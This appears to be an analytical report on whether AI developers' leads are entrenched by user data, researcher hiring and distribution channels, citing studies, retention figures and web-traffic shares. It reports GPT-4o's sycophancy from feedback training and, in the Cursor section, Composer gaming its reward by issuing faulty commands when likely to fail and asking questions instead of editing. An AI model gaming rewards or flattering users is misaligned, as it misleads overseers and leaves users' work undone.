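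More users would not have prevented this. Suppose that people give flattering answers a thumbs-up 3 percentage points more often than plain answers that are just as good. With 10,000 ratings of each kind, the typical error in each approval rate is about half a point, small enough to detect the 3-point difference. With 100 million ratings of each kind, the error falls to 0.005 points, but the difference is still 3 points and still misleading. A huge audience lets a developer measure what people like more precisely, but a modest one is enough to measure it well.

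In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better goal but harder to train for, because a person still using ChatGPT after three months may have had hundreds of conversations, and nothing shows which answers made them stay.

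### What developers gained from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Developers who run their own models on the site see every question those models receive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%.

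To test how much such data helps, they trained three versions of the same small language model for the same number of steps. Examples from the Arena made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data, and the rest came from a general collection covering subjects such as mathematics, code and languages. They then compared each version with a small model from Meta on 500 difficult Arena questions, using GPT-4o as the judge.

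| Share of training examples from the Arena | Wins against Meta's model on Arena questions | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena data doubled the win rate on Arena questions but didn't improve general knowledge. Singh and colleagues concluded that developers were tuning their models to the site. The experiment therefore measured how well a model fits one leaderboard's questions and its voters' tastes, not how much it improves in general. Similarly, Meta tested 27 unreleased models on the Arena before launching Llama 4, which still fell far behind the leader on Epoch AI's index.

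The gains also shrank as the share of Arena data grew. Raising it from zero to 30% of the training mix added about 6 points to the win rate per 10 percentage points of Arena data, and raising it from 30% to 70% added fewer than 2 points per 10. The experiment also used little data. At 1,300 steps of 128 examples each, the 70% version saw at most about 116,000 Arena examples, which a service with a million users could collect in a day.

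Fresh data may be more useful than a large stock of old data. About 7% of the questions that Singh and colleagues received from the Arena in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January, so a developer that sees this month's questions can prepare for some of next month's. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site and received less of its data, so they had a stake in showing that the data matters.

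### Code that users keep or reject

Programming tools supply a clearer signal than chatbots, because the programmer either uses the suggested code or doesn't. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published the most detailed accounts of training on such decisions. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model on more than 400 million requests a day.

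In a simplified version of the method, the model gets 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is 40%, a suggestion earns 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 points on average, which is better than staying silent. At 10% the average is −0.15, so silence is better. The average is zero at 25%, so training steers the model towards suggestions with at least that chance of acceptance.

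The method needs fresh data because each update must be calculated from suggestions made by the current version of the model. Cursor therefore released a new version, collected users' responses and trained again. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, which at 400 million requests a day covers 25–33 million requests. A rival with a tenth of the traffic would need 15 to 20 hours to collect as many, so a large user base lets a company learn faster.

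The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. If both figures are relative changes, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. Programmers will have welcomed fewer interruptions, but the result is weak evidence that their responses improved the model's code.

In March 2026 Cursor reported using the same approach on Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks, with a new version about every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in a controlled comparison with users, programmers kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These are small gains for a company with so much data. Cursor said the signal was noisy and that it takes large batches of data to see any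 progress.

Training on user interactions also rewarded tricks. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer had issued a faulty command, so Composer could avoid a bad score by issuing one whenever it was likely to fail at a task. Later, Composer began asking users questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the scoring. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people complain when their work doesn't get done.

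Cursor's advantage comes from owning the editor, which lets it see whether programmers keep the code a model writes. A developer that sells a model to other companies usually sees only the request and the reply. The data loop may therefore help companies that own popular applications more than the companies whose models run inside them. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor built Composer 2.5 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Composer 2.5 came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Cursor didn't disclose all of its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much user data contributed to that result.

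### Agents' work as a source of practice tasks

An agent's record of a job can be more useful for training than a chat. The record contains the starting files, the instruction, every command the agent ran and the final result. A developer could turn this into a practice task by restoring the original files, giving a new model the same instruction and checking whether its solution works.

Many records lack a reliable check, though. An agent may write a program that runs but does the wrong thing, and only the customer knows. Long jobs also produce less feedback. Composer's users now respond within about an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work unattended for hours at a time. They think the feedback will be clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

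Copying a customer's files into a training task also requires the customer's permission, and businesses with valuable code are the least likely to give it. AI developers can partly avoid this problem by recording their own staff's work. OpenAI's researchers already use agents heavily, and no customer contract covers the records of that use.

### What customers let developers keep

Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in. It then changed its rules to allow training unless they opt out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). The change covers free and paid individual plans, including coding sessions. If a user allows training, Anthropic keeps new and resumed conversations for five years instead of 30 days. It doesn't train on conversations the user has deleted.

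Anthropic's rules for training on user data exempt businesses, governments and universities, as well as anyone who reaches Claude through the programming interface, directly or through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Its terms for schools bar it from training on their content. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use, and many of them are presumably on similar terms. Its revenue and the user data it can train on therefore come largely from different customers. OpenAI has a much larger consumer audience, so it should have more conversations it may train on, but these are mostly everyday questions rather than the professional work that brings in the most money.

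A dispute in 2026 showed how strongly some businesses feel about their data. In June, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some kinds of misuse are visible only across many requests, so the company's automated systems need stored data to find them. Anthropic said it would not train on this data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. But customers who wanted these models could no longer choose zero data retention, under which Anthropic stores nothing.

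Anthropic discussed the problem in its prospectus, and thezvi counts it among the reasons for the company's weaker third quarter. By November Anthropic had relaxed its data retention policy. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, and that a new system will let businesses keep the stored data in cloud storage they control. Customers who object to a developer keeping their data for 30 days for safety purposes are unlikely to let it train on their work unless the developer offers something substantial in return.

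### What a rival can use instead

A developer with few users can pay people to produce much of the training data that a large user base supplies for free. After pretraining, OpenAI first trains its models on example answers, some of them written by people. A doctor or programmer paid by the hour can explain why an answer is wrong and write a better one, which is much more informative than a thumbs-down. Since this costs money, a developer that relies on it needs revenue or investors more than it needs users.

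Developers can also build training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a program checks the result. For example, an agent might have to fix a bug so that all the tests pass. Cursor still trains Composer mainly this way despite its user data, and Jackson and colleagues say this method has worked very well. They find the computer easy to simulate but the user much harder. Data from real users should therefore help most with unclear requests, changes of mind and matters of taste, where no automatic test exists.

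A third substitute is synthetic data, meaning examples that a model writes. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer can generate many similar questions from a small sample of real ones. It can also use the sample only to decide how much mathematics, code or conversation to include in training. In both cases, a few thousand real questions may provide much of the benefit of millions.

A rival can also train on the leader's answers. Vipra and Korinek mentioned Alpaca, an early example trained on a closed model's outputs. The leader's answers reflect whatever it has learned from its users, so the rival gets some of that benefit without the users. But Cliqz still struggled with rare queries after learning from Google's results, and a model trained on the leader's answers may similarly struggle with unusual requests.

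Each substitute reduces the data term in the loop-gain formula. The substitutes are strongest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, where developers also compete hardest.

### How to detect a data advantage between developers

The experiments by Cursor and by Singh and colleagues compare versions of one company's model. They can show that user data helps, but a data advantage also requires that a developer with ten times as many users benefits noticeably more from their data. The cleanest test would copy the Cliqz experiment. A developer would train the same model with 1%, 10% and all of its user data, then ask people to rate the results on later requests without knowing which version they are seeing. If the 10% version is nearly as good as the full one, a rival with a tenth of the users would have only a small data disadvantage. The test would have to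 cover unusual requests separately, because in search engines more data kept helping with those.

Comparing companies is harder because they also differ in compute, staff and methods. The best evidence would come from skills that depend on people's judgement. If user data improves models, the developer with the most users should have a larger lead in interpreting vague instructions than in mathematics, where users' opinions add little.

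Anthropic's policy change in the autumn of 2025, which made coding sessions on individual plans available for training, allows only a rough before-and-after comparison. Claude did very well in coding in 2026, but Anthropic was also spending several times as much on research compute and had been strong in coding before the change, so the effect of the new data can't be separated from these other factors.

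User data seems to have only a small effect on a model's overall ability. Anthropic reached first place on Epoch AI's index with far fewer users than OpenAI, and Google has rarely held first place despite its enormous audience. User data could still have a larger effect on how pleasant or convenient a model is to use, because the index gives little weight to those qualities.

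## Whether top researchers gather at the leading developer

A developer with few users can buy or generate much of the data it lacks, but it can't generate experienced researchers, and each researcher usually works for one company at a time. If the best researchers gathered at the leading developer, rivals would struggle to replace them. But many top researchers changed employers in 2025 and 2026, often joining companies that didn't have the best model.

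### How hiring could extend a lead, and what works against it

The talent loop starts when a developer's new model beats its rivals'. The developer's researchers can use the model to write code and run experiments, often before outsiders get it, so they achieve more than they would elsewhere. Revenue buys compute, which lets each of them test more ideas. Their shares rise in value, and the company's name looks good on a CV. Other able researchers join, partly to work with those already there, and their discoveries go into the next model. According to The VC Corner's *Anthropic Just Hired a Nobel Laureate*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2026 to start a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

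A rising share price also gives employees the means to leave. Anthropic sought money at a valuation of $4.1 billion in 2023 and listed at $1.5 trillion in November 2026, about 366 times as much. An employee who received $100,000 of shares at the earlier price would have about $18 million if later share issues halved the stake, enough to retire or start a company. Someone who joined after the listing can't expect the same gain, because another 366-fold rise would make Anthropic worth about $550 trillion, more than four times the world's annual output. A researcher who wants a fortune may do better at a new company.

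A successful developer also fills its senior posts, and much of its later hiring is outside research. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. OpenAI's 21 chip design openings were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. One advertisement can lead to several hires or none, so these figures are only a rough guide to whom a company wants to hire.

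Disputes also split teams. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google in 2021 because it wouldn't release a chatbot he had helped build, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking information about its model designs. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the three had warned colleagues about designs that could make AI harder to understand or control. OpenAI said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns, but the researchers dispute this.

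When a researcher leaves for a rival, the leader loses that person's work, and the rival can gain someone who knows which experiments failed. In the loop-gain formula, this lowers p, the part of a lead that survives imitation. Fortune (2025) reported that companies were using strict noncompete clauses, which bar people from joining a competitor for a time, to keep AI researchers. But California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, doesn't enforce these clauses against employees.

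### Who keeps researchers and who loses them

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to calculate the share of employees who stayed at least two years. It was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, though LinkedIn doesn't separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of the company. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

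Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 during 2023, according to The Information, so its 80% figure probably describes fewer than 200 people, too few to distinguish it from DeepMind's 78%. The gap with OpenAI is probably real. OpenAI had 770 employees when Anthropic had 300, so if everyone had been equally likely to switch, about 2.6 people would have moved to Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI. The difference in size could therefore explain part of the 8-to-1 ratio, but not the remaining factor of three.

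A year later, Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) published the results. The table shows them alongside SignalFire's figures and Epoch AI's index.

| Developer | Staying two years | Hires per leaver | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 | Points behind the leader, 1 September 2026 |
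|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% | 0 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 0.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 5.4 |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | – | 7.3 |

A fast-growing company makes many hires per departure even if people leave at an ordinary rate. Dividing yearly growth by one less than the number of hires per departure removes that effect. By this measure, for every 100 people at the start of a year, Anthropic loses about 7 (152 / 21) and OpenAI about 21 (97 / 4.7). SignalFire's two-year figures imply yearly losses of about 11% at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI. The two sources used different methods and periods, so their rough agreement makes it more believable that Anthropic retains people better than OpenAI does.

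The clearest change over time is DeepMind's decline, from about 12 hires per leaver in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind still gained specialists in language models and related systems over the past year. Zeki says it is losing ground in these areas because specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners, but with two hires per leaver, about 31 specialists arrived for every 19 who left. DeepMind may have lost the more experienced ones, though. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left.

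The destinations of researchers who left DeepMind fit poorly with the talent loop. Over the year to August 2026, 25% of them joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index for most of that year but attracted the fewest of the three. Meta was far behind on the index, yet it attracted 1.5 times as many as OpenAI.

Total headcounts are less informative about researchers. Epoch AI's staff data suggested in 2025 that OpenAI's headcount was growing 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's threefold, according to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*. If those rates held, Anthropic would have about 14,000 employees in 2027 and OpenAI 7,400. Mint's figure of $6.6 million in revenue per Anthropic employee over the past 12 months implies about 5,300 staff, up from about 2,000 a year earlier. The counts aren't directly comparable, according to Epoch AI's *AI companies*, because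 Google has support staff outside DeepMind who do work that OpenAI's own employees do. Data on xAI are poorer still, since SignalFire left it out for being too new and Nolan gives no figures for it.

Nobody seems to have published a study of how much attracting more top researchers improves a developer's models. In the table, the two companies that keep or add researchers fastest also have the best models, so the two may be connected. But four companies are too few to test this, and generous funding from investors also let Anthropic and OpenAI hire quickly.

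### Meta's hiring campaign

Meta's Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025, and two months later Meta began hiring on an unusual scale. It paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* described pay packages across the industry worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and apparently billions for a few people. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed the report. Tulloch turned Meta down that summer but joined in the autumn.

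Meta hired many of the people it wanted, but it also appears to have lost many. Keenable's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* counts 29 researchers and technical leaders who joined Meta from other frontier developers between January 2025 and August 2026, including 13 from OpenAI and 13 from DeepMind, and 18 who left. The count is only a rough guide, because Keenable compiles these lists automatically from press reports and its totals for nearly the same period differ widely from page to page.

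Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) also reports that several prized recruits soon left Meta, some of them for OpenAI. Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) reports that Tulloch decided to leave after less than a year but stayed until the company had launched its Muse models and assistant. The three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, joined Meta with their team in June 2026 and left within four months. In Gold's *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (2026), a Meta spokesman says the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* adds that he attributed the split to different ways of working.

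Meta's models improved, but not enough to compete for first place. Between Llama 4's release and September 2026, Meta's lag behind the leader on Epoch AI's index shrank from about ten months of progress to about six, though the September scores may miss the latest Muse models. Better researchers may explain part of the gain, but Meta was also spending heavily on data centres. Some of the gain may also have come from starting at an unusually weak model, since an earlier Llama model had nearly matched the leader.

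The campaign shows that a trailing company with enough money can attract top researchers quickly. It also suggests that hiring them one by one doesn't reproduce a team that has trained several models together. Axios notes that research programmes depend on trust and knowledge that take a long time to build, and that frequent departures interrupt projects.

### New companies founded by people who left OpenAI

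OpenAI's loss of Anthropic's founders is the strongest example of a leader losing people who then overtake it. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues, according to Contrary Research. OpenAI still released ChatGPT and GPT-4 without them, and Anthropic didn't pass it in sales until 2026. The founders also stayed together. In its share prospectus, Anthropic gives its seven co-founders joint control of a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

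Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. He said it would release no product before it had built a safe superintelligence, so outsiders can't measure its progress with ordinary tests. Its chief executive left for Meta in 2025.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines in 2025, and four of its co-founders left within a year. The fourth, Lilian Weng, said in July 2026 that the role was harming her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help build their successors. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way*, an automatic compilation, counts six researchers who left Thinking Machines, four of them for OpenAI.

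In 2025 Sequoia Capital named these two companies and DeepSeek as newcomers that claimed to compete on talent more than on compute. By the following summer, two of the three had lost founders to richer companies. Anthropic had the advantage of starting earlier, before most investors and large companies were competing for top researchers, and it raised enough money in time to rent the chips its researchers needed.

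Prominent researchers are still starting new companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round and is valued at $5.1 billion. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop. Both companies are too new to judge. They matter to a leading developer even if they fail, because a researcher who can raise a billion dollars has a good alternative to staying.

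### Prestige, pay and compute per researcher

People who switched from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 left the company with the better models, more revenue and a far better-known product, so the prestige of being ahead can't explain their choice. SignalFire credits Anthropic's culture, which gives researchers independence and doesn't force them into management, and adds that engineers like to work on products they use, such as Claude. These are SignalFire's interpretations, which its LinkedIn data can't confirm. Cheap early shares may have mattered as much.

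When Meta made its offers in the summer of 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match them. He said this would be unfair to equally talented people whom Meta hadn't approached, and that staff were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop. Zeki's figure of 22 hires for each person who left Anthropic in 2025 supports his claim that staff were staying. But staying didn't mean accepting a low income, because their shares were rising fast. Axios reports that Amodei has since worried privately about people joining for the money rather than the mission.

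More compute helps a company recruit, but it isn't enough to keep people. Google, which has more AI compute than anyone else, paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring Shazeer back, and made him a leader of its Gemini models. He left for OpenAI less than two years later, in June 2026. The next day John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced that he was joining Anthropic. Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including poor morale, frustration over Google's place in the race, cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and shares in companies about to go public. Some researchers had joined to do open-ended science but ended up building products. DeepMind had also begun to delay some papers for six months so that competitors couldn't use them.

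Compute per researcher is a better measure of what an individual gets than total compute, but outsiders can estimate it for few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $1.4 million per employee in 2023, using the year-end headcount, and $7.5 million in 2026. Some of this compute serves customers, and not every employee does research, but a researcher there can probably run far more experiments than in 2023. Anthropic's strongest period of recruiting from OpenAI began before most of that increase, so compute per employee is more likely to have helped keep people than to have attracted the first recruits.

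Anthropic's listing will help separate these causes. The company can no longer offer recruits shares in a business about to go public, and many of its long-serving employees can afford to leave. If they stay while its models remain strong, pay was not the main attraction.

### Which comes first, the researchers or the lead

Anthropic was attracting researchers from OpenAI by 2024, about two years before it passed OpenAI in sales, and they probably helped it take the lead. Famous researchers joined as Anthropic caught up, including Karpathy in May 2026 and Jumper in June.

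A leading developer doesn't always keep its staff. OpenAI led for most of the time after GPT-4's release, yet it kept a smaller share of its staff than Anthropic or DeepMind did. DeepMind fits the talent flywheel better, since its recruiting worsened as it fell behind in chatbots. But a good part of that decline came from changes Google made to catch up, such as shifting researchers towards product work.

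Researchers may care less about a company's current rank than about where they expect it to be in a few years and how much of the gain they can share. That would help a promising challenger more than an established leader, as it helped Anthropic. But hiring stars moved Meta closer to the front without taking it there, so the effect has limits. For talent to entrench a leader, the company would have to keep attracting researchers after its shares had become expensive and its best jobs were taken. OpenAI didn't manage that against Anthropic, which now faces the same problem as its former rivals' senior researchers raise billions for their own companies.

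## Distribution channels and defaults against model quality

A better model earns its developer more only if people switch to it, and many people use whatever is already on their phone or in their office software. The best measurements of how much these channels keep people from switching come from web search, where Google pays for default placement and economists have paid people to stop using Google. The record in AI is shorter and more mixed. Gemini gained many users while Google was promoting it through its own products, but Copilot gained few from its place in Windows and Office.

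### What a default is worth in search

Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android devices, according to the US monopoly ruling. Geoffrey Manne, a critic of that ruling, thinks being the default matters much less than the size of the payments suggests. Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly* quotes him pointing out that Google handles 80% of searches even on Windows devices, where the default browser is Microsoft's Edge and the default search engine is Bing.

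But many Windows users have installed Google's Chrome browser, which has Google as its default. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) found that 73% of participants who used Edge still searched with Bing. That is only about 66 people, and those who disliked Microsoft's products most had probably left Edge already. Still, most people who stay with Edge seem to keep its default search engine.

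The study, a field experiment, first appeared as a working paper in January 2025. In March and April 2024 the researchers recruited 2,354 Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop computer. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two months, and 1,461 of them stayed to the end and met the conditions for the analysis. Before the experiment, 96% used Google for most searches. The researchers then randomly assigned Google users to treatments, three of which appear in the table.

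| What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches during the payment | Bing's share by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Asked people to choose a default engine, without payment | – | 2.5% |
| Paid people to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 60% | 22% |
| Paid people $10 to use Bing for two days, with no reminder afterwards | 73% | 40% |

Almost no Google users switched when asked to choose a search engine, so most preferred Google or thought they did. After two weeks with Bing, a third of the people paid $10 to switch kept it when the researchers asked them to choose freely. Of those who kept it, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it (they could give more than one reason).

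The two-day payment had the largest lasting effect because nobody reminded its recipients to switch back. In the exit survey, 42% of the recipients still using Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered, while 38% said they wanted to keep using it.

Many people had only a weak preference for Google. A payment of $1 for two weeks raised Bing's share to 31%, and $10 raised it to 64%. But $25 raised it only to 74%, so about a quarter of searches still went to Google.

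The experiment also tested how much quality matters. For half of the Google users in the $10 group, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results on every page, putting the least relevant links at the top. These people clicked the top link much less often and rated Bing lower, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That estimate is compatible with no fall or a fall of up to 9 points.

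Allcott and colleagues combine these results in a model of how many people use the engine that isn't their default. With switching costs left out, because they found them negligible, it comes to

share of the alternative = (1 − φ) × S

where

- φ is the share of people who never reconsider their default, which they estimate at 34%;
- S is the share of everyone else who would pick the alternative, given what they believe about it.

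Suppose that 20% of attentive people would pick the alternative before trying it and 35% would afterwards. Its share is then 13% if nobody tries it and 23% if everybody does. A default therefore protects the leader because some people never think about switching, and because the rest don't try the rival and so never learn that they have underestimated it.

In the researchers' simulations, Bing would have 24% of the US desktop market instead of 11% if people were attentive, knew both engines and could switch effortlessly. A screen that asks Chrome users to choose an engine when they install the browser would add only 1.3 points to Bing's share. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points, but it would leave people worse off by $73 a year on average, because many who strongly prefer Google would be stuck with Bing. The most promising policy was to start everyone on Bing and ask them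 to choose an engine later, which would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users almost no worse off.

Allcott and colleagues estimate from Bing's own records that giving Bing Google's click data would raise its click-through rate on new queries only from 23.5% to 24.8%. If reversing the results on every page lowered Bing's market share by only about 3 percentage points, this small improvement wouldn't win many users. They call this part of the analysis speculative. It also concerns an engine that is already large, whereas the Cliqz experiment found that a small one had far too little data on rare queries.

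The participants were people who take surveys for money, who may be quicker than most to change a habit for $10. The study didn't cover phones. Microsoft supplied the Bing records. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

The experiment suggests that a small lead may bring an AI developer little revenue (a low r in the loop-gain formula) wherever the better product is not the default. It also suggests that a company with a strong distribution channel can gain users permanently by getting them to try a product they had dismissed.

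### Chatbots with a channel and chatbots without one

Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives monthly estimates from Similarweb, which measures web traffic. The table covers seven chatbots and shows each one's share of their combined worldwide web visits.

| Assistant | Its maker's own channels | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
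| ChatGPT | None comparable | 76.5% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemini | Android, Google Search, office software | 5.6% | 14.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude | None comparable | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok | The social network X | 1.0% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Copilot | Windows, Edge, Office | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

ChatGPT's visits fell slightly, from 6.17 billion in October 2025 to 6.05 billion a year later, while visits to all seven chatbots together grew by 27%. Most of the growth went to Gemini and Claude, and of those two only Gemini had a large distribution channel.

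Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) dates Gemini's sharp rise to about September 2025, when Google was pushing Gemini and an AI mode deeper into its search engine. Google's models were also improving, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on Epoch AI's index for a few weeks at the end of 2025, so distribution can't explain all of Gemini's gains that winter. It explains more of the gains in the following months, when Gemini's share kept rising, reaching 28.6% in June 2026, although OpenAI had the highest-scoring model for nearly all of that time.

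The share then fell for four months in a row while Google kept all its distribution channels. By September, Google's best model was 5.4 points behind the leader on Epoch's index, though the timing alone doesn't prove that weaker models caused the fall.

Gemini's share of web visits doesn't closely track Android use, as we would expect if Android were the main reason for its gains. In September 2026 it had 20% of visits in India and 26% in Brazil, where Android dominates, but 36% in Japan, where iPhones are unusually popular. In Italy it led ChatGPT by 44.8% to 43.5%. These shares understate Android's contribution because they exclude people who use Gemini through Android itself. Alphabet reported 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app in July 2026, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT in September.

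Copilot is the clearest case of a distribution channel failing. Microsoft could put it in front of most of the world's office workers and licensed models from OpenAI, so a weak model doesn't explain the failure. Copilot's web visits in the United States roughly doubled in the spring of 2026, but about two-thirds of visitors left after a single page, and Momentic suggests that another Microsoft product was sending them there. By October, worldwide visits were 39% below their April level. Most Copilot use is inside Windows and Office, which web data doesn't cover, so its 0.7% share in that data greatly understates its reach. The low share does show that few people who encountered Copilot at work sought it out elsewhere.

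Meta's experience falls between Google's and Microsoft's. Its assistant, Meta AI, is built into apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram, which billions of people use. Momentic leaves Meta AI out of its comparison because use inside those apps doesn't show up as visits to a separate website. *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia's decision on remedies in the search case, gives Google's estimates of each assistant's daily queries in the spring of 2025. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion, Meta AI more than 200 million, the Gemini app 140 million and Grok 75 million. Distribution through Meta's apps had put a weaker model in second place, with about a sixth of ChatGPT's queries. These estimates are a year and a half old and come from a competitor.

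Counts of app users can differ a lot from counts of web visits. Apptopia, a company that tracks apps, estimated that Grok had 15.2% of the chatbot app market in January 2026, up from 1.6% a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). That was more than four times its share of web visits. Apptopia also estimated that ChatGPT fell from 69.1% to 45.3% and Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. Web visits show a similar pattern for these two, the largest chatbots.

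Claude grew without any comparable channel to consumers, but its growth doesn't follow its place on the index either. Visits to Claude doubled between February and March 2026, when OpenAI's models were ahead. They stayed near a billion a month through the summer, although Anthropic took first place in June. They rose 24% in October, after Anthropic released three new models in just over two weeks. Web visits are also a poor guide to income, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales while Claude had less than a fifth of ChatGPT's visits.

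A distribution channel may be better at getting people to try an assistant than at making them regular users. Similarweb compared the share of each app's monthly users who open it on a given day. ChatGPT had the highest share, and Claude's was slightly higher than Gemini's, although Gemini had many times as many users. Some of Gemini's users probably tried it because it was easily available and use it only occasionally.

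### Phone makers and the limits on exclusive deals

A developer that doesn't make phones can pay for a place on another company's. Apple began building ChatGPT into its devices in December 2024, under an agreement to share revenue. Samsung signed a deal with Google for Gemini the following month. Motorola agreed to install Perplexity, an AI search service, on new phones, but not on the home screen. Users also couldn't start it by voice.

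These deals haven't guaranteed growth. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell by about 20 percentage points in the 18 months after it arrived on Apple's devices. Perplexity's visits fell by 60% in the year to October 2026, though more Americans use Perplexity through its app than on the web. A distribution partner can also make a deal with a competitor, as Apple did in 2026 when it made an arrangement with Google for its voice assistant, Siri.

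Judge Mehta tried to keep Google from using its search money to lock up this market too. His September 2025 decision covers the Gemini app as well as the search engine, for six years. Google may not

- license its app store only to phone makers that also install or feature Gemini;
- make payments for one of its apps depend on placement of another;
- require a partner to keep Gemini for more than a year in return for a share of revenue;
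- forbid a partner to offer a competing assistant.

Google is still allowed to pay for placement, because Mehta concluded that a ban would seriously harm the phone makers and browser developers that depend on the payments. He also refused to order choice screens, partly because nobody had shown that they increase competition among search engines. The Bing experiment supports him on that point. Both sides have appealed, so these rules could still change.

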